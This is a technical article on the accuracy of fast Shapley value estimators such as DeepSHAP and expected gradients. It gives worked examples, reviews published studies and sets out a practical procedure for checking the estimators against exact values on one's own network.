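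This test works because permutation sampling is unbiased. Expected gradients can be biased estimates of Shapley values, so the same kind of test can make the wrong order look statistically significant. In the example above, a is the more important feature, but each draw puts b ahead by 0.8 with probability 1/3 and behind by 0.2 with probability 2/3. After 100 draws, b's average lead is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.047, or 2.8 standard errors above zero. After 1,000 draws, it is about 9 standard errors above zero.

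### The top feature and the sign of an effect

People who use attributions mostly care about order and sign. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what would make two explanations of the same prediction disagree. A different set of top features was named by 21, a different sign by 19, a different order among the top features by 18, and a different order between particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score, by 16. All but one thought the values themselves could not be compared between methods.

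For the top feature of one prediction to be identified correctly, the order condition must hold between that feature and every other one. For a list of the top five to be correct, the condition must hold between each feature on the list and each feature off it, so the list can be correct even if the order within it is wrong.

An estimated attribution has the correct sign if its magnitude is larger than its error. If the added term $0.8b$ is replaced with $-0.6b$, the exact attribution of b is −0.1, but both fast methods give +0.07. One of the data scientists described a similar conflict, in which two explanations disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against a loan denial. Small attributions are most at risk, since only a large error would change the sign of an attribution near the top of the list.

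### Rankings over many inputs

A global ranking orders features by their importance across a whole dataset. The usual score is the mean absolute attribution over many inputs. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) notes that people commonly report only this ranking, without the direction of the effects, their uncertainty or their stability.

Averaging over more inputs removes the noise from the choice of inputs but not the bias, because the average approaches the population mean of $|\hat\phi_i|$ rather than that of $|\phi_i|$. These two means differ by at most the mean absolute error of feature $i$. With enough inputs, two features therefore keep their global order if the gap between their scores exceeds the sum of their mean absolute errors.

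How much the bias affects the ranking depends on the data. One example is the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1) + 0.8b$ with baseline (0, 0), where a and b can each be 0 or 1. DeepSHAP is wrong only at (1, 1), because at most one feature differs from the baseline at the other inputs.

| Share of inputs at (1, 1) | Share at each other input | Exact scores (a, b) | DeepSHAP scores (a, b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
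| 25% | 25% | 0.63, 0.53 | 0.58, 0.57 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.80, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.75 |

When all four inputs are equally common, DeepSHAP gets the global order of importance right even though it gets the order wrong at (1, 1). When a and b tend to occur together, the global order is also wrong, and using more inputs would not correct it.

Taking absolute values before averaging also turns the sampling noise from expected gradients into an upward bias, whereas in an average of signed attributions the noise cancels over many inputs. If a feature's exact attribution is always 0 and its estimates have normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, its score approaches 0.08 as inputs are added. More draws per input would reduce this bias, but more inputs would not. A feature can therefore move up the global ranking only because its estimates are noisy.

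A few studies have produced global rankings with both fast and sampled methods. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) compares two methods on networks that predict how long patients survive. GradSHAP(t) computes expected gradients at each point in time, while SurvSHAP(t) relies on sampling. On simulated data, both methods recovered the preset order of five features for three types of survival network. This is good evidence for the global ranking, though the test is easier if the gaps between the five preset effects are large. The paper also reports a better balance of speed and accuracy for GradSHAP(t), but it measures accuracy with a sum check, which doesn't test the order of the features.

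In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) compared global rankings from KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP on ordinary fully connected networks with rankings from their own method, which splits a function into single-feature effects and interactions. They found rank correlations of around 0.93. These correlations don't directly measure how well KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP agree, because two rankings that each correlate at 0.93 with a third could correlate with each other at only 0.73. Ferrere and colleagues also caution that global agreement does not establish that the methods agree on single predictions.

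*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) applied DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP to a network that reads many channels of signals over time. The two methods agreed very strongly on which channels mattered most overall, but they could still differ on when in the recording a channel mattered. Someone could therefore use either method to decide which sensors to keep, but might get different answers about which moment triggered a detection. The study has no exact Shapley values to check those answers against.

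### Feature selection

People also use global scores to decide which features to drop before training a new model. For this purpose, an error matters only if it moves a feature across the cutoff. Even then it may be harmless, because if two swapped features carry nearly the same information, the new model will do about as well with either.

A more serious failure is giving a useful feature a score of zero. This happens with the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b - 1)$ when the baseline is (0, 0) and the features are 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the other three inputs, so b determines the output when a is 1. But DeepSHAP and expected gradients give b a score of zero at all four inputs. If the inputs are equally common, the exact mean absolute Shapley values are 0.375 for a and 0.125 for b.

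A user who removes features with no measured importance would delete b, and a network retrained without b could not distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 1). A more varied background set would have prevented this. The input (1, 1) differs from the baseline (1, 0) only in b, and with that baseline both methods correctly give b an attribution of −1.

### A scientific claim checked against exact values

The clearest test of a scientific conclusion is in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, where Bödeker, Kusters and Müller used DeepSHAP to find out what neural networks had learned about correcting errors in a quantum memory.

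The memory uses the Steane code, which stores one qubit (the quantum version of a bit) in seven physical qubits. Repeated parity measurements produce syndrome bits, which reveal errors without disturbing the stored information. In a hook error, a single fault during a measurement spreads to two of the seven qubits, more than the code can ordinarily correct. An additional qubit produces a flag bit when this happens. The decoder has to combine a particular flag bit with a particular syndrome bit to correct a hook error, so the claim that it has learned to do this is about an interaction between the two bits.

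To test whether the decoder treats a flag bit and a syndrome bit as a pair, Bödeker and colleagues correlated the two bits' attributions across inputs. If it does, the attributions should rise and fall together. The correlations were higher for the pairs that signal hook errors.

Bödeker and colleagues then checked DeepSHAP against exact Shapley values on a separate decoder, a dense network without recurrent layers. Its 12 input bits were three syndrome bits and three flag bits from each of two measurement rounds. They computed both kinds of values for 14,000 inputs, with 1,000 training samples as the background. Each method gave a 12-by-12 matrix of correlations between the bits' attributions. The two matrices showed similar patterns, though DeepSHAP seemed to assign more credit to hook-error configurations. They concluded that the differences did not change their interpretation.

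That conclusion is reasonable for the study's question, since the pattern also appears with exact values. But a correlation between two bits' attributions doesn't depend on the size of either. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3u + v - 3)$, where u is the flag bit and v the syndrome bit, and the baseline is zero. It turns on only when both bits are 1. The exact attributions are then 0.5 and 0.5, while DeepSHAP gives 0.75 and 0.25. Both methods give both bits 0 on all other inputs. The correlation between the two bits' attributions is therefore exactly 1 under either method, although DeepSHAP gives the flag three times the credit of the syndrome bit. The study does not report the error on individual attributions, the order of the bits for single inputs or the agreement in sign, so it can't support claims about any of these.

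The exact and DeepSHAP calculations may also have had different targets. Bödeker and colleagues write that they set excluded bits to their average value, which suggests a single mean baseline for the exact values, whereas the DeepSHAP software averages over the background samples. If the calculations differed in this way, some of the gap between the matrices is not approximation error.

The paper's main results come from LSTM decoders, recurrent networks that multiply signals by learned gates. The Rescale rule doesn't cover these gates, and the dense test network has none, so the check doesn't establish that DeepSHAP is equally reliable on the LSTMs. With two rounds of measurements, an LSTM decoder takes 24 bits as input, so computing exact values for one input and one baseline would take about 17 million evaluations, which would be feasible for a handful of inputs.

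How much this matters depends on what else supports each claim. Bödeker and colleagues followed one LSTM decoder through 50 passes over the training data. The hook-error correlations separated from the others as the decoder learned to correct single faults, then levelled off above 0.25 around pass 30. They also tested the decoder directly by placing every possible single fault in the circuit, and found it could correct them all from pass 27. The claim about when the decoder learned to correct single faults therefore doesn't depend on DeepSHAP.

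The paper suggests using the correlations in place of such tests in real experiments, where nobody can place faults at will. The bias would be a bigger concern there, because on the dense network DeepSHAP was biased towards hook-error configurations, which makes a decoder look as if it has learned the right rule. A decoder might then pass a cutoff such as 0.25 with DeepSHAP values but fail it with exact values.

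They also found that a decoder with two outputs, one for each type of logical error, seemed to apply the signature of one type to the other. DeepSHAP alone could in principle produce this pattern, since it can assign nonzero attributions even to a network whose output is always zero. But the two-output decoder also made more errors than the single-output ones, which supports the view that it malfunctioned but doesn't prove why.

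### DNA motifs

No published study appears to have run the same analysis of DNA motifs, the short sequence patterns that a network detects, with both DeepSHAP and Shapley values estimated from many samples. In their DNA experiment, Ancona and colleagues measured errors at individual positions but did not test whether the methods lead to the same motifs.

Some errors would be harmless. If an estimator moves credit from one letter of GATAA to another, the motif's total stays the same, and a search for stretches with high attributions would still find it. The relative importance of two motifs is less reliable. If a network responds only when both are present, it may behave like the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(3u + v - 3)$, with u and v now measuring how well each motif matches. DeepSHAP and expected gradients would then rate the first motif three times as important as the second in every sequence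 that contains both. A biologist would correctly conclude that both motifs matter, but would also think the first matters more, which is wrong. Adding sequences would only make that mistake look better supported.

### Agreement between explanation methods

Agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy when the methods share a bias. In this section's opening example, DeepSHAP and expected gradients agree perfectly, but both are wrong. This matters because people often run several methods and trust a result when the methods agree. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 22 of the 25 data scientists said that they almost always use more than one method for the same prediction.

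Explanation methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients but not DeepSHAP, on tabular, text and image data. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some predictions. On a news classifier, KernelSHAP's average rank correlations with the other methods were only about 0.2 to 0.4. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work by Neely and colleagues, who found disagreement among several methods, including DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP.

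None of these figures is an error rate for Shapley value estimates. Some of the methods, such as the plain gradient, aren't designed to estimate Shapley values. Others may differ because they use different baselines. When two methods disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is closer to the exact value.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses across the whole study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide. KernelSHAP with enough samples is a sound choice over Integrated Gradients for recovering Shapley values because it converges to them, but its popularity with participants is not evidence for that choice.

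*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree on them. This training could make the attributions more accurate if it pushes the network towards functions on which all the methods are exact, such as linear ones. It could also produce a network on which two methods make the same mistake. Distinguishing these outcomes would require a comparison with exact values.

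### Conclusions from exact values

An exact Shapley value can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In the sign example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1) - 0.6b$, the exact attribution of b at (1, 1) is −0.1, but removing b lowers the output from 1.4 to 1. A reader could wrongly conclude from the negative sign that removing b would raise the output. The value is negative because it averages b's effect when a is absent, −0.6, with its effect when a is present, +0.4. DeepSHAP's positive attribution has the wrong sign as an estimate of the Shapley value, but here it happens to be consistent with the drop in output when b is removed.

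*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that exact Shapley values may be the wrong goal for explanations. It also reports that the SHAP software reproduced the exact order of all the features for only 3.53% of the inputs tested. That figure is not specific to DeepSHAP, and the test is very strict, since swapping only the two least important features counts as a failure.

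Many users want to learn about the world, not about a particular network. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) define the target using the true average outcome for each combination of feature values, which a trained model only approximates. If the model is used instead, its errors bias the average absolute or squared Shapley value. This bias is too large for a valid confidence interval unless the model's error shrinks unrealistically fast as the data grows, and it remains even if every Shapley value of the model is exact. They correct for it with additional terms estimated from the data. A doctor who wants to know which patient attributes affect the outcome of a risky treatment would need this kind of correction as well as an accurate estimator.

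## How can a fast estimator be checked on one's own network?

Anyone with a trained network can check DeepSHAP or expected gradients by computing precise Shapley values for a few dozen inputs and repeating the analysis with them. The comparison is informative only if both calculations use the same output, baselines and features, and the software applies the fast method correctly.

### Fix the conclusion

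A check should start with the claim the attributions are meant to support, because that claim determines what to measure. "Debt ratio is the most important feature overall" depends on a global ranking, while "Late payments raised this applicant's risk" depends on the sign of one attribution on one input. It also helps to decide in advance how many failures are acceptable. A bank that sends every declined applicant a reason can tolerate fewer wrong top features than an engineer who is deciding which sensors to keep.

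### Match the output and the baselines

Both fast methods are exact on a linear model, so we can use one to measure how much apparent error a mismatched reference can create. Suppose a network's logit (log-odds) is $2a + b$, the input is (1, 1), and the background set contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). DeepSHAP returns 1 for a and 0.5 for b, which are the exact marginal values. Each row below changes one thing about the reference.

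| Reference | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | 1 | 0.5 |
| Baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the probability | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Conditional values, with a and b always equal in the data | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A careless comparison would count every one of these gaps as approximation error, although DeepSHAP has none here.

The easiest way to match the baselines is to save one array and pass it to both calculations, but some packages alter the array before using it. For example, Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.deep_explainer module* can summarise a large background set as a few cluster means, each weighted by the number of rows it represents. A reference calculation that uses the original rows then computes Shapley values against a different baseline.

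For classifiers, the log-odds are usually the safer output to explain. TrustyAI, another explanation package, has a setting that converts explanations of a probability into log-odds units, but averaging over baselines before converting gives a different result from converting first. If the probabilities against two baselines are 0.5 and 0.99, the log-odds of their average are 1.07, while the average of their log-odds is 2.30. DeepSHAP on the logit averages the log-odds, so the reference should too.

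The appropriate reference uses the marginal value function, although SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer, the library's version of DeepSHAP, describes the target as conditional expectations. The reference should also keep each baseline row intact, as DeepSHAP does. Chen and colleagues describe other value functions that draw each absent feature separately, either from its own column or uniformly from its range. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often, the function $ab$ averages 0.5 over intact rows but 0.25 when $a$ and $b$ are drawn separately.

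### Group the features

Grouping inputs makes enumeration possible on networks with too many inputs to enumerate individually. Sixteen image patches have 65,536 coalitions, however many pixels each patch contains. The reference Shapley calculation should switch all members of a group together. A group's attribution from DeepSHAP or expected gradients is the sum of its members' signed attributions, with absolute values taken only after summing.

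Some features have to be grouped anyway. If a dataset stores a category as several 0/1 columns, switching them separately produces inputs with two categories or none. For text, the *FAQ* for Captum, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch, recommends summing attributions over all dimensions of the vector that represents a word. The reference Shapley values for comparison should then be computed by replacing the whole vector at once.

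As the earlier product $abc$ showed, the sum of exact Shapley values can differ from the Shapley value of the group. The Harsanyi amounts $I(S)$ give the size of the difference, because each is split equally among features or, when groups are the players, among groups. For a group $G$, the difference is

$$\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i - \phi_G = \sum_{S:\, S \cap G \neq \varnothing} I(S) \left( \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} - \frac{1}{k(S)} \right)$$

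where $k(S)$ is the number of groups with at least one member in $S$. For $abc$, with b and c in one group, the bracket is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. It is zero for any interaction inside a single group, and for any pair of features in different groups. So summed values are exact if no interaction involves more than two features. An interaction among nine pixels of one patch and one pixel of another is a bad case, because the first patch gets 90% of it by summing and 50% as a single player.

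If the user's claim is about pixels but the reference treats patches as players, this gap reflects a mismatch between the two. The gap is an error if the user presents the sums as Shapley values of the patches.

An accurate total for a group of features doesn't establish that each feature's attribution is accurate. In the one-neuron example, DeepSHAP's errors on the two features are −0.17 and +0.17, so if both belonged to one group, its total would be exact.

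### Choose the inputs

A random sample of 40 or 50 inputs shows how often the fast values fail in ordinary use. A second sample should come from near the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is close to the cutoff. People often want explanations for these cases, and a small change in one feature can reverse the decision. The results for the two samples should be kept separate, because a pooled error rate would not describe typical inputs.

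### Rule out software faults

DeepSHAP needs a rule for every nonlinear operation in the network. If an operation has no rule, the software may treat it as linear and use the ordinary gradient. This implementation fault is separate from the bias that remains when every rule works as intended.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates the fault on a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. (tangermeme is a library for analysing such networks.) One custom layer had no rule, and the attributions missed the change in output by 0.66 to 1.40. Once the layer had a rule, the discrepancy fell below 0.000001. With the faulty version, a weak GATAA motif appeared to matter, and it disappeared after the correction. Captum gave the same wrong attributions as tangermeme, without a warning, so agreement between two libraries does not rule out a fault.

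The libraries differ in how much they check.

| Library | Sum check | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP (DeepExplainer) | on by default | 100 or 1,000 recommended |
| Captum (DeepLiftShap) | off by default | at least 2 required |
| tangermeme | automatic, with a warning | 20 by default |

SHAP's documentation does not list the supported layers, so its additivity check is especially important. Users may be tempted to turn the check off when it fails. In one GitHub issue, a developer links a failure to a known SHAP bug and turns the check off in a project's tests, but warns that the values may then be inaccurate.

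Captum's documentation and code disagree about what it supports. The FAQ warns that DeepLIFT does not work properly with functional nonlinearities, meaning operations that a programmer calls directly instead of defining as a layer. But Captum's source code, as of June 2026, has rules for many of these, including ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax, max-pooling, multiplication and matrix multiplication. An installed release may be older, so users should check their own copy. In the newer code:

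- If a network uses the same ReLU layer twice, the calculation stops with an error. Defining a separate layer for each use fixes this.
- The internal gates of PyTorch's built-in LSTM remain out of reach. A custom LSTM exposes them.
- The rules for functional operations assume that the first dimension of the data separates inputs from baselines. The code checks only that this dimension has an even size, so a network that rearranges its dimensions could get wrong multipliers.
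- The rule for a softmax layer gives each class's change in probability to that class's own logit. If two logits go from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the first class's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27, but its logit hasn't moved, so the attributions sum to 0. Explaining the logit avoids this problem.

One can test a network by turning off dropout, which randomly disables neurons, and computing the sum check separately for each baseline, since discrepancies of opposite sign can cancel in an average. tangermeme's discrepancies were around 0.0000001 on a CPU and usually between 0.00001 and 0.0001 on a GPU. Its developer suggests that values regularly above 0.01 indicate a missing rule. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* adds that the discrepancy must be small relative to the prediction, so 0.0001 is harmless when the prediction is 0.1, but 0.00001 is worrying when the prediction is also about 0.00001. If the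 cause is unclear, one can repeat the calculation in double precision, which shrinks rounding errors to about 10^-16 but leaves the error from a missing rule unchanged.

The check can also raise false alarms. Captum reported discrepancies of 2.3 to 3.8 for correct attributions because the calculation came after a DNA-specific adjustment that the user had supplied.

Passing the check does not remove the method's own bias. Captum's new multiplication rule is the product rule from the earlier $ab^k$ example. For $ab^2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), it assigns 0.25 to feature $a$ if the code multiplies $a$ by $b$ twice, and 0.5, the exact value, if the code squares $b$ first. In both versions, the attributions have the correct sum and the software has no fault.

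For expected gradients, the discrepancy should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, which the user should set explicitly and record. If the discrepancy stops shrinking, the network may contain a jump that the gradient misses, or the two calculations may use different baselines.

### Compute the reference

Enumeration is simplest with up to about 16 features or groups. With more, one can sample until the standard error is well below the difference the claim depends on. For example, if the two leading features differ by 0.10, a standard error of 0.01 on each is reasonable. If there are too many features to enumerate but the network is small, the guaranteed bounds of Boetius and colleagues may determine how the features rank.

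Default settings can make a KernelSHAP reference wrong. TrustyAI's default is 2,048 samples plus two per feature, which is about half of all coalitions for 12 features but 0.2% for 20. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers module*, an automatic setting first selects the top features when the samples cover less than 20% of the coalitions, and the Shapley values of the remaining features then differ from those estimated with the full set. This selection should be off when computing a reference. Witter and colleagues' cross-fitted estimator is an unbiased alternative.

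### Measure the error, then test the claim

RMSE, rank correlation, top-feature agreement and sign agreement cover most uses. Each metric needs a confidence interval, which one can calculate by resampling the inputs many times and recalculating the metric. Each resample should keep all features of an input together, because their errors are related. One should also test any claim based on the fast estimates by repeating the original analysis with reference values.

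### An illustrative case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank uses a ReLU network with 12 input features to predict whether a borrower will default. The bank wants to claim that debt ratio matters most overall, and to tell each declined applicant which feature mattered most. It uses DeepSHAP on the log-odds, with 100 training rows as baselines.

The bank tests 40 random applicants and 20 near the cutoff. Enumeration takes 409,600 evaluations per applicant, or about 25 million for all 60. The sum check passes for every baseline, but the first comparison gives an RMSE of 0.31. The enumeration had used one average applicant as its baseline. When both calculations use the same 100 rows, the RMSE for the random applicants falls to 0.06.

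| Measure (95% interval) | Random applicants | Near the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE in log-odds | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.94) |
| Correct top feature | 37 of 40 (80% to 97%) | 14 of 20 (48% to 85%) |
| Correct sign for late payments | 40 of 40 (91% to 100%) | 19 of 20 (76% to 99%) |

The bank then recalculates the global ranking, using only the random applicants.

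| Mean absolute attribution | Exact | DeepSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt ratio | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Income | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Late payments | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Debt ratio leads income by 0.21 (interval 0.12 to 0.30) with exact values, so the claim about debt ratio holds. The order of income and late payments is less certain. Income leads late payments by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) with DeepSHAP, which looks like a real difference, but by only 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) with exact values. Because the exact interval includes zero, 40 applicants are too few to establish that order.

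The individual explanations fail the test. Near the cutoff, 6 of 20 applicants would have received the wrong main reason, despite a rank correlation of 0.90. Since exact values are feasible to compute for 12 features, the bank should use them for everyone who gets an explanation.

The bank also tries expected gradients on the random applicants. The RMSE is 0.15 with 200 draws and 0.08 with 20,000. If the squared sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of draws, almost all of the remaining 0.08 is bias, and more draws would not make expected gradients as accurate as DeepSHAP on this network.

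### When to use which values

Fast values are good enough to support a claim if the claim has passed a test on the same network, with inputs and baselines like those in actual use. Global claims with a wide margin are the most likely to pass. The test needs repeating after retraining, because DeepSHAP's error depends on how the network computes its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves.

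When there are hundreds of features and reference values for all of them would take too much computation, the fast values can be used to choose which features to check. The shortlist should be generous and include any feature suspected to matter for other reasons, since both methods can give a useful feature a score of zero. The shortlisted features' contributions can then be sampled while the other features continue to enter and leave coalitions as before. Fixing the others at their actual values would change the Shapley values being estimated. Each shortlisted feature needs at most two evaluations per sampled order, so checking ten out of 500 features takes at most 20 evaluations per order instead of 501.

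Sampled or exact values are better when a single explanation affects someone, when the top features have similar attributions, or when a claim depends on the sign of a small attribution. They are also safer for networks with gates or custom layers until a test shows that the fast method works on those networks. With 12 features, there may be little reason to use a fast estimator for individual explanations.
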